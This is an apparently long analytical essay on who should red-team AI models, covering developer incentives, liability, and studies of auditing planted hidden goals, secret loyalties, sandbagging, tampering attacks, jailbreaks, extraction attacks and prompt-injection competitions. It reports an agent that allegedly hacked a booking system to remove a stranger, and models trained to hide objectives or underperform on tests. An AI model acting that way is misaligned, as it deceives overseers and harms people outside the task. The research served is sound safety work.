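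The search is worth 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, to society, which is twice its $500,000 cost. It is worth only 10% of $2 million, or $200,000, to the developer, so a developer that considers only its own money won't search.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* its size, *C* the cost of the search and *s* the share of the harm that the developer bears. The search benefits society if *pH* > *C*, but it benefits the developer only if *spH* > *C*. In this example, the search would pay for itself only if the developer bore more than half of the harm, but it bears a fifth. The example assumes that the search is certain to find the flaw and that the repair costs nothing. If the search had a 60% chance of success, it would still be worth $600,000 to society but only $120,000 to the developer.

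Axios describes a small case in which a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. That person had no part in choosing or testing the agent.

If the objection is right, developers will still search, but too little. It also suggests that they will search hardest for flaws that harm their own customers. When a prompt injection makes Atlas send a resignation letter, the victim is OpenAI's customer, who can complain and leave. When a jailbroken chatbot writes a fraudulent letter, the user gets what he wanted and the victim is a stranger, so the developer probably bears a much smaller share of the harm. In Piao and colleagues' survey, vendors accept reports of prompt injection far more often than reports of jailbreaks, which fits this pattern, though the vendors give other reasons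 for the difference.

### Liability as a remedy

One reply is that courts can increase the developer's share. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The developer in the example would be liable for the full $10 million, so the $500,000 search would be worth making. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. An essay in Tech Policy Press makes a similar case.

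But Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. A victim would then have to prove negligence, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care in testing, releasing or monitoring the model. Calo thinks that even liability for negligence can push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

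Negligence law requires someone to decide how much searching is reasonable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that people have long tried to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development and still disagree sharply. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* reports that American efforts to pass laws making software developers generally liable have mostly faltered, although ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, still applies.

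Liability is meant to encourage developers to search for vulnerabilities, but it can also discourage them. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, but warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a possible lawsuit in which the company's test data and early drafts of its safety language come out before trial, and the plaintiffs use them as evidence that the company knew the danger and chose speed.

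The same illustrative flaw shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the developer finds it but can only reduce the chance of harm from 10% to 4%. Society's expected loss falls from $1 million to $400,000, so the search is still barely worth its $500,000 cost. But if harm occurs, a jury now reads the internal report and makes the developer pay all $10 million. The developer's expected loss rises from $200,000 to $400,000, so it would be better off not looking, even if the search were free.

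Developers gain less from ignorance if liability doesn't depend on what they knew. Ramakrishnan proposes letting victims take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime. He still concludes that lawsuits after the event aren't enough, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate risks properly beforehand.

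### Reputation and compulsory testing

Reputation could also make developers search, since a company known for unsafe products may lose customers. But this works only if customers can tell which products are safe. Anderson illustrates the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers at first offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, and the price drops to $1,000.

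An AI developer that spends heavily on finding flaws can face the same problem as someone selling a good used car to buyers who can't tell it from a bad one. If customers can't distinguish the developer's model from one that a competitor barely tested, they won't pay more for it. Publishing the flaws it found might even make the developer's model look worse than the competitor's. Reputation works better once somebody exposes the differences, as users did when they publicly demonstrated attacks on Atlas within days of each other. To that extent, reputation depends on people outside the company looking for flaws.

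A government can instead require the search, as some laws now do. In the example, the search costs the developer $500,000 and brings it $200,000 in benefits, a net loss of $300,000. If an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing that the developer skipped the search, a fine of more than $3 million makes searching cheaper than skipping it.

The weak point of requiring developers to test their own models is that inspectors can check whether a test took place much more easily than whether the testers tried hard. A company that gains nothing from finding flaws may run the cheapest test that satisfies the rule. The developer's better access to the model doesn't help if the company doesn't want to use it. A list of compulsory tests also covers only the dangers the regulator has already thought of.

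### Blind spots

Even a developer that wants to find every flaw may overlook some because of how it thinks about the product. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and soon withdrew it after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

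Automation can reproduce such blind spots on a larger scale. Perez and colleagues tested DeepMind's chatbot by using the same underlying model to write the questions and to answer them. They saw an advantage in this, because the questioner could usually write about the topics on which the chatbot had problems. But they warned that a model's biases from training limit the questions it writes. The program that judges the answers is also limited, since a classifier built to spot hate speech won't detect misinformation.

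One version of the questioning model, trained with reinforcement learning, got offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so its high success rate came from a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI's attacker is also trained with reinforcement learning, and a developer that uses this method has to check that the attacker keeps finding different kinds of attack.

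Outsiders have different blind spots, and some of them can compare products. Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet and later published research warning that all AI browsers are open to attacks such as indirect prompt injection, as Fortune (2025) reported in December. Brave has a commercial interest here, but a company that tests only its own browser would have trouble discovering that the whole category shares a weakness. OpenAI's account also offers support for searching by developers, since its internal attacker found strategies that outside reports had missed. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many of the outsiders' strategies its internal attacker missed.

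### Marking one's own work

A developer that searches its own model usually also decides how serious the results are and whether to release the product anyway. The people who report a dangerous flaw may be delaying a launch their colleagues have worked on for a year. This can affect the result even if they don't lie, since they can stop the search early, describe a finding as minor, or test the version of the model most likely to pass.

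Hiring a contractor doesn't necessarily solve this. Anderson compares two ways of certifying the security of computer products. Under its Orange Book standard, the American government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the company selling a product paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate it, and could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. The threat of losing their licence was supposed to keep the laboratories honest, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the system had performed satisfactorily in none of them.

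His evidence is one expert's experience of conventional software, and he doesn't claim that paid evaluators always give in. But it suggests that working for a different company doesn't make a tester independent if the developer chooses and pays her. Under the Orange Book, by contrast, the evaluator would suffer if the product failed. A developer's own red team can be in a similar position if the developer has to pay for the damage, as the American banks did when they couldn't prove a customer wrong.

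## What experiments show about the value of seeing inside a model

The case for leaving the search to developers depends heavily on their ability to see inside the model. Researchers can measure how much this helps by planting a flaw in a model and asking testers with different kinds of access to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether testers missed it, whereas nobody knows how many flaws testers miss in a real product.

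### A hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means earning high marks from the system that grades a model without doing what its developer wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

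*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that read the model's activations could recover the goal, whereas asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. This suggests that seeing inside helps, but one model and four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. A team can also fail because its members are less skilled or make an early mistake.

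### Weights or training data

A tester inside the company might find a planted flaw by studying the weights or by coming across the training examples that taught the model to misbehave. She would need only the training data to find those examples.

Lamerton and Roger tested how much can be learned from the data. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician. The models did this only when a user already held extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. With users who held such views, the models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of conversations.

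The researchers then tried five black-box methods of exposing the loyalty. None worked when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when she also knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour, in a total of 2,100 attempts across seven trained models. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, but many methods still failed every time. The range of questions was narrow, though, because each method used ten handwritten prompts, each sent three times. An automated auditing agent, which could hold whole conversations, also failed to tell the trained models from normal ones unless it knew the politician's name.

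Reading the training data worked much better. Another language model rated 100 random conversations from each training set by how worrying they were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when they were more common.

The study shows that training data can reveal something that outputs don't. It doesn't show whether the weights would have revealed it too, because none of the auditors had them. The data monitor's task was also fairly easy. If 3% of the conversations are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one bad one about 95% of the time. But Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which around 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. If someone hid 250 documents among a million, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 2.5%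 of the time. The developer would have to screen the whole collection and look into every false alarm.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If the test checks whether the model can help with a cyberattack, a sandbagging model looks safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which the testers got more access partway through. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which two.

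In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their activations, but couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and judged only Cedar, which was a sandbagger, fit for deployment. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

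Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, one of the two models that were deliberately underperforming. After Cedar was trained on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply on several tests. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The blue team ran out of time before trying fine-tuning on those exercises, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The method also produced false alarms, since one honest model gained 10 points on a science test.

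Several features of the contest blur the comparison between the two phases:

- By the second phase, the blue team had already spent 160 hours with the models, so part of the improvement could come from extra time.
- The first phase wasn't black-box. The blue team had probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations. They correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had trained into other models, such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.
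- The red team could train its models to evade black-box tests but not to evade white-box ones, which gave inside methods an advantage they might not have against a determined opponent.

Fine-tuning was the most useful tool in this contest, and a developer can offer it to outside testers through an API. The result therefore supports giving testers more access, but not necessarily having the developer's own staff do the testing. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a developer can deal with a sandbagging model without first detecting the sandbagging. Training on one correct example of a task removed both sandbagging models' underperformance on that task.

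### Changing the weights to test the model

Fine-tuning can also show whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge or only made it harder to reach. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made 65 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using methods meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the model's input and six that tampered with its weights or activations.

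Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute also ran an input attack that they kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The tampering attacks available to an inside tester also took less computation than the leading input attacks.

The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. In one version, the erasure method reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Nearly all of the knowledge was still in the model, and testers using only inputs would have seen almost no sign of it.

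For an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune, this directly measures the danger. But a developer with inside access may not use it. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't report any tampering attacks before release.

Tampering results are harder to interpret for a closed model. Che and colleagues suggest treating them as a cautious estimate, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. But the estimate can be very cautious. A developer that learns its model can reach 66% after fine-tuning still doesn't know whether any user could get past 28% with prompts alone. The tampering results modestly improved predictions of how well the worst input attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

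Charnock and colleagues cite this study as evidence that access to a model's activations gives more robust results than queries alone. But its strongest attacks used fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so it is weaker evidence for the value of only reading activations.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench compares auditing tools on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in all, and ended each with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right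 in 35.5% of investigations.

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent, and success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58%. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

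A misleading tool can make a tester worse, even though she could in principle ignore it, because following up its results takes effort. The agent could write only a limited amount before it had to guess. One white-box tool, meant to push the model toward honesty, often made it report faults it didn't have. The agent spent effort on these false leads, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. A company's own red team could waste time in the same way.

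These results don't show that black-box access is better in itself, because the improvement came from the second model's help. Without that help, three of the black-box tools scored between 34.5% and 35%, no better than chatting. The white-box tools had no equivalent help, and most of them read the model's activations on the same 50 general questions, whatever the agent suspected. Black-box access in this study also allowed more than an ordinary account does, since the agent could write the opening words of the model's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation.

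The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The chatting agent found this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret, raised that to eight, and another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, raised it to 14. Two black-box tools each raised it to 15. Another group of models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with these models. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

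A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Black-box techniques were the most effective for all three kinds of secret, and white-box techniques also helped, but less. The auditor was a small language model that guessed the secret from each technique's output. It was told in advance what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender task it had only two answers to choose from. A tester of a real product rarely starts with so much information.

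### Jailbreaks

There is much less evidence that seeing inside a model helps with jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with access ranging from outputs alone to full white-box, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one jailbreak defence, an attack using gradients succeeded 96% of the time and one without them 98%. In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

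In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a fully automated method with only black-box access had produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest safeguards then in use.

These results show that inside access isn't necessary, but it could still be useful. When two attacks both succeed almost every time, their success rates don't show which was easier. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence, so they weren't comparing levels of access. If gradients cut the computing power needed for an attack by a factor of ten, this kind of experiment would miss it.

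### Hidden behaviour and visible misuse

The results suggest that inside access matters more for behaviour that is hidden or rare than for misuse that shows in the output. A plausible reason is that someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot knows what he wants and can usually tell from each reply whether he is getting closer. But a tester looking for a secret loyalty doesn't know which conversations would trigger it, and might not recognise it if she saw it. She could find hints in the training data or activations that ordinary replies don't contain.

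The experiments on secret loyalty and sandbagging fit this idea, but AuditBench and the study by Cywiński and colleagues seem to contradict it, because in both the best tools for finding hidden things were black-box. Part of the explanation is that "hidden" covers very different cases. One AuditBench model's flattery was hidden only in the sense that the model wouldn't admit to it. The model flattered people in ordinary conversation, so the agent could notice it by chatting. Chat alone was also enough for the agent to identify, in 60 of 64 runs, a model that withheld information to protect animals.

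Sandbagging is much harder to detect. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a smaller, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked just like that model's genuine mistakes. The blue team could not tell from the answers alone whether Cedar lacked an ability or was hiding it. To find out, the team needed to see what Cedar could do after a little training.

The value of inside access therefore seems to depend on how often a behaviour appears and whether a tester would recognise it. If it appears often and is easy to recognise, as with most jailbreaks, an outsider with an API can find it. If it is rare but recognisable, as with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, a black-box tester may still find it with help in generating varied conversations. Inside access, including fine-tuning, seems most valuable when the behaviour looks innocent. The secret loyalty falls in between, because a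 tester would recognise encouragement of violence as abnormal, but the black-box auditors never triggered it without knowing who the politician was.

Experiments on misuse also provide evidence against the idea. Che and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to draw out more harmful answers than input attacks did. But a fine-tuned model differs from the one the public uses. The attack reveals what the refusal training left in place, and a tester still has to find a jailbreak that works on the deployed version.

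### How far planted flaws can be trusted

All the experiments on hidden behaviour used flaws that researchers had planted, mostly in open-weight models, many of them small. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion weights, and every model in Che and colleagues' study had 8 billion. Two of the three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues studied were in models with 9 billion weights.

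Deliberately planting a flaw in a model can make it artificially easy to see from inside. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a flaw that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this effect in two of their experiments by mixing in ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret.

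A planted flaw can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. The red team in the sandbagging contest trained its models to underperform without having to reason about it first. A model that began hiding an ability without being trained to might have to work out when and how to do it, and a tester who could read its reasoning might catch it.

How someone plants a flaw may matter more than which tools the tester has. In AuditBench, some models learned their planted behaviour from documents that described it and others from sample conversations that demonstrated it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles the models that companies sell.

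### A fair comparison

An experiment to isolate the value of inside access would randomly assign testers to groups that examine the same model and differ only in their access. Four groups would separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data: one with neither, one with only the weights, one with only the data, and one with both.

A fair comparison of testers with and without access to the weights would give both groups equal compute and equal time, which the two phases of the sandbagging contest didn't have. An equal number of attempts wouldn't be enough, because a tester with gradients gets more information from each run and also uses more compute. Both groups would also need to know the same amount about the defence. A developer's red team usually knows how the safeguards work, so if it beats outsiders, that knowledge may be the reason, rather than its access to the weights.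 An experimenter could give both groups the same description of the safeguards, or withhold it from both.

Skill is harder to equalise among people, but an AI auditor can start every test with the same abilities. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audits medical prediction models in separate sessions, using a tool that lets it query each model and do calculations. The tool conceals whether a model contains a planted flaw, so flawed and clean models answer in the same form. In a secondary test, the auditor also gets the weights, but only for two networks without any flaw, so the test can show whether seeing the weights leads to false alarms but not whether it helps the auditor find flaws.

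Every comparison should include clean models, because a tester who flags every model will never miss a flaw. False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where planted flaws are presumably rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have one, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of clean models. It will flag nine flawed models and 99 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

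Recording how sure testers are would also help. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) describes a set-up in which the auditor uses two black-box and two white-box methods and rates its confidence after each guess. The ratings show whether a model misled the auditor into a confident mistake or only left it unsure. This matters to a developer because an unsure tester will probably keep looking, while a confident one will stop.

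The last requirement is a large enough sample. If 40% of teams could find a flaw through an API and 70% could find it with the weights, an experimenter would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At 160 person-hours per team, that comes to more than 13,000 hours of skilled work. An AI auditor can repeat the search with far less human work, but the result then depends on how well that auditor uses each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often had the right evidence and still guessed wrong. In one case, where the planted flaw was faking solutions to programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to the closely related topic of input and output formats in competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

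## The argument for outside testers and what they have found through APIs

Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and leaks usually show in what a model writes or does, so anyone with an ordinary account can look for them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case that developers need this outside help. Its 34 authors, who come from machine learning, security, law, social science and policy, argue that the means of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those for ordinary software.

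### Why a developer's own team might not be enough

An internal team is small for what it has to cover. In a talk on the paper, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that the companies' testers include a fluent speaker of each. Outside testers are more numerous and varied, and a doctor among them may notice dangerous medical advice that an engineer would miss. Developers partly accept this argument. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the discovery of new risks among the benefits of outside help, and cites GPT-4o's voice mode, which sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it.

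Outside testers also work under the same conditions as attackers, so if a tester gets past the safeguards, an attacker could too. They test the finished product, with its classifiers, account limits and hidden instructions in place, and they know about as much about it as a stranger would.

The other two premises are that outsiders don't answer to the developer and that the public therefore has more reason to believe them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a scale of independence from first-party testing by the developer's staff, through second-party testing under contract, to third-party testing by people with no contract. Independence alone doesn't make a tester credible, though. A stranger who posts a screenshot of a jailbreak is fully independent, but people have little reason to believe her until someone else reproduces it.

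Longpre doesn't propose replacing internal teams, which he says have great expertise and deeper access. He calls internal and outside testing complementary. People from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting programmes for other companies, helped to write the paper and have an interest in its proposals. People from Google and Microsoft, which would receive many of the reports, also helped to write it. It is a position paper, and its premises need checking against what outsiders have found.

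### Training data from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, through its ordinary API. The model had looked unusually safe under earlier methods. When the researchers adapted an attack that worked on other models, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it returned belonged to long passages copied from known web text. They then found a way to make the chatbot drop its conversational style, after which it copied training data about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal details of real people.

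The $200 doesn't include the work of confirming the result. The researchers didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of web text and searched it for matches to the model's outputs, which took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores. OpenAI could easily have checked the same outputs against its own files, but the researchers found the flaw without that access.

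The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days to address it before they published. The attack worked on none of the other commercial models they tried, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model, so the case is now of historical interest. It supports the premise about the attacker's conditions particularly well, because refusal training had hidden the leak from the usual tests without removing it. It fits the picture of a varied public less well, because seven of the paper's ten authors had posts at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and the other three worked at universities.

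### Part of a production model

Many of the same researchers made a second discovery. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the secret weights of OpenAI's models.

The method relies on how a language model's last step works. The model first condenses the input *x* into a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*x*), and then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

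*z* = *W* · *g*(*x*)

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so *z* is very long, but every *z* comes from only *h* numbers. After about *h* different inputs, each new list of scores is therefore a combination of the earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, which roughly indicates the model's size and which developers often don't disclose. On an open model with *h* = 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048. The same lists also reveal *W*, except for a change of coordinates that outputs alone can't determine.

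For less than $20, the researchers recovered this entire matrix for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only *h*, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost less than $2,000. They used an ordinary API account, but the API returned some output probabilities and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Under the usual definitions, this is grey-box access, and anyone could buy it at the time.

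OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped check the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The fix was quick and effective, partly because the flaw was in what the API returned rather than in the model's behaviour. It may have made good-faith testing harder, since any restriction on output probabilities removes information that helps testers search for vulnerabilities.

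### Anthropic's public challenge

In both of those cases, specialists chose their own target. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests in which the company set the target and invited everybody to take part. The contests tested classifiers meant to protect Claude against universal jailbreaks in particular.

In the first contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat exchanges.

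For the first five days of Anthropic's contest, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. If the contest had ended after five days, it would have recorded none of these successes. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total and published their names and the general types of attack that worked.

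The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when it found a gap.

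Anthropic said it would use the results to improve the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming a later version, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Unless the later testers were a good deal more skilled, this is weak evidence on its own that the new version is harder to break, because 1,700 hours is less than half the testing that had produced one universal jailbreak in 2025. If such jailbreaks still turned up once in 3,700 hours on average, a search of 1,700 hours would find none about 63% of the time.

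The programmer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's framing of the first contest because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His point seems right for many kinds of misuse, since a person who wants one forbidden answer doesn't need a method that produces all ten. Anthropic required all ten answers because it is most worried about someone getting help with a whole dangerous project.

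### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, regularly runs such contests on a platform called the Arena. In its first competition, in September and October 2024, Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for $40,000 in prizes.

The next large competition, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, moved from chatbots to agents with simulated tools. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, for example by getting an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The paper also reports that every model failed repeatedly at every type of task. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for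 attacks typed directly into the chat.

A third competition, in late 2025, added the condition that the agent's final message must not reveal the hijacking to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

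Participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly what action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Competitions like this match an attacker's conditions only loosely, because the organisers make the task easier to collect more data.

Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received all the attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from one of those institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains that a fixed set of test attacks becomes less useful as developers train against it, while human contestants adapt to each defence. A competition also lets customers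 compare models from rival companies under the same rules. A developer could run that comparison itself, but few people would trust the result if its own model came first.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October it relaunched the Arena, which opened with a challenge called IPI Black (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection). Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the relaunch as a search for a new generation of testers from all backgrounds. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios every week until 2 November. The targets are agents running in software that companies ship, which addresses some of the doubts about earlier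 rounds. Reflection AI calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far, but as a sponsor it has an interest in presenting the challenge favorably.

### Who the outsiders are

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Developers probably wouldn't have hired him for a red team, so his success is good evidence for the premise about variety.

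A large crowd of testers seems useful mainly because it is more likely to include a few highly skilled people. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came entirely from one person. The supply of such people may be shrinking, because attacking an agent takes more technical preparation than manipulating a chatbot through conversation. Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although he thinks an undergraduate from any field could still become fairly competent without years of practice.

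The competitions are also only partly independent. The developers whose models are attacked pay for many of the prizes. Gray Swan sells them security services and runs private competitions for them, in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, from a regional edition of Forbes, notes that the company's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. None of this suggests that anyone altered the results, which are unflattering to every sponsor. But the competitions are closer to second-party than to third-party testing, and the public has reason to believe the results more because the method is published and the government institutes have copies of the data than because the organiser is independent of the industry.

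### An internal attacker against the crowd

In July 2026 OpenAI published evidence in favor of testing by developers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections by attacking a varied set of other models, which learn to resist it at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13% on an internal copy of the late-2025 Gray Swan scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

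The two efforts were unequal. The human contestants, competing for a share of $40,000, divided their time among 13 models. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second part of the competition and got less attention than the others. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a product. Still, the result weakens the argument from numbers, because a developer willing to pay for the computing power can make more attempts on a known scenario than any crowd will.

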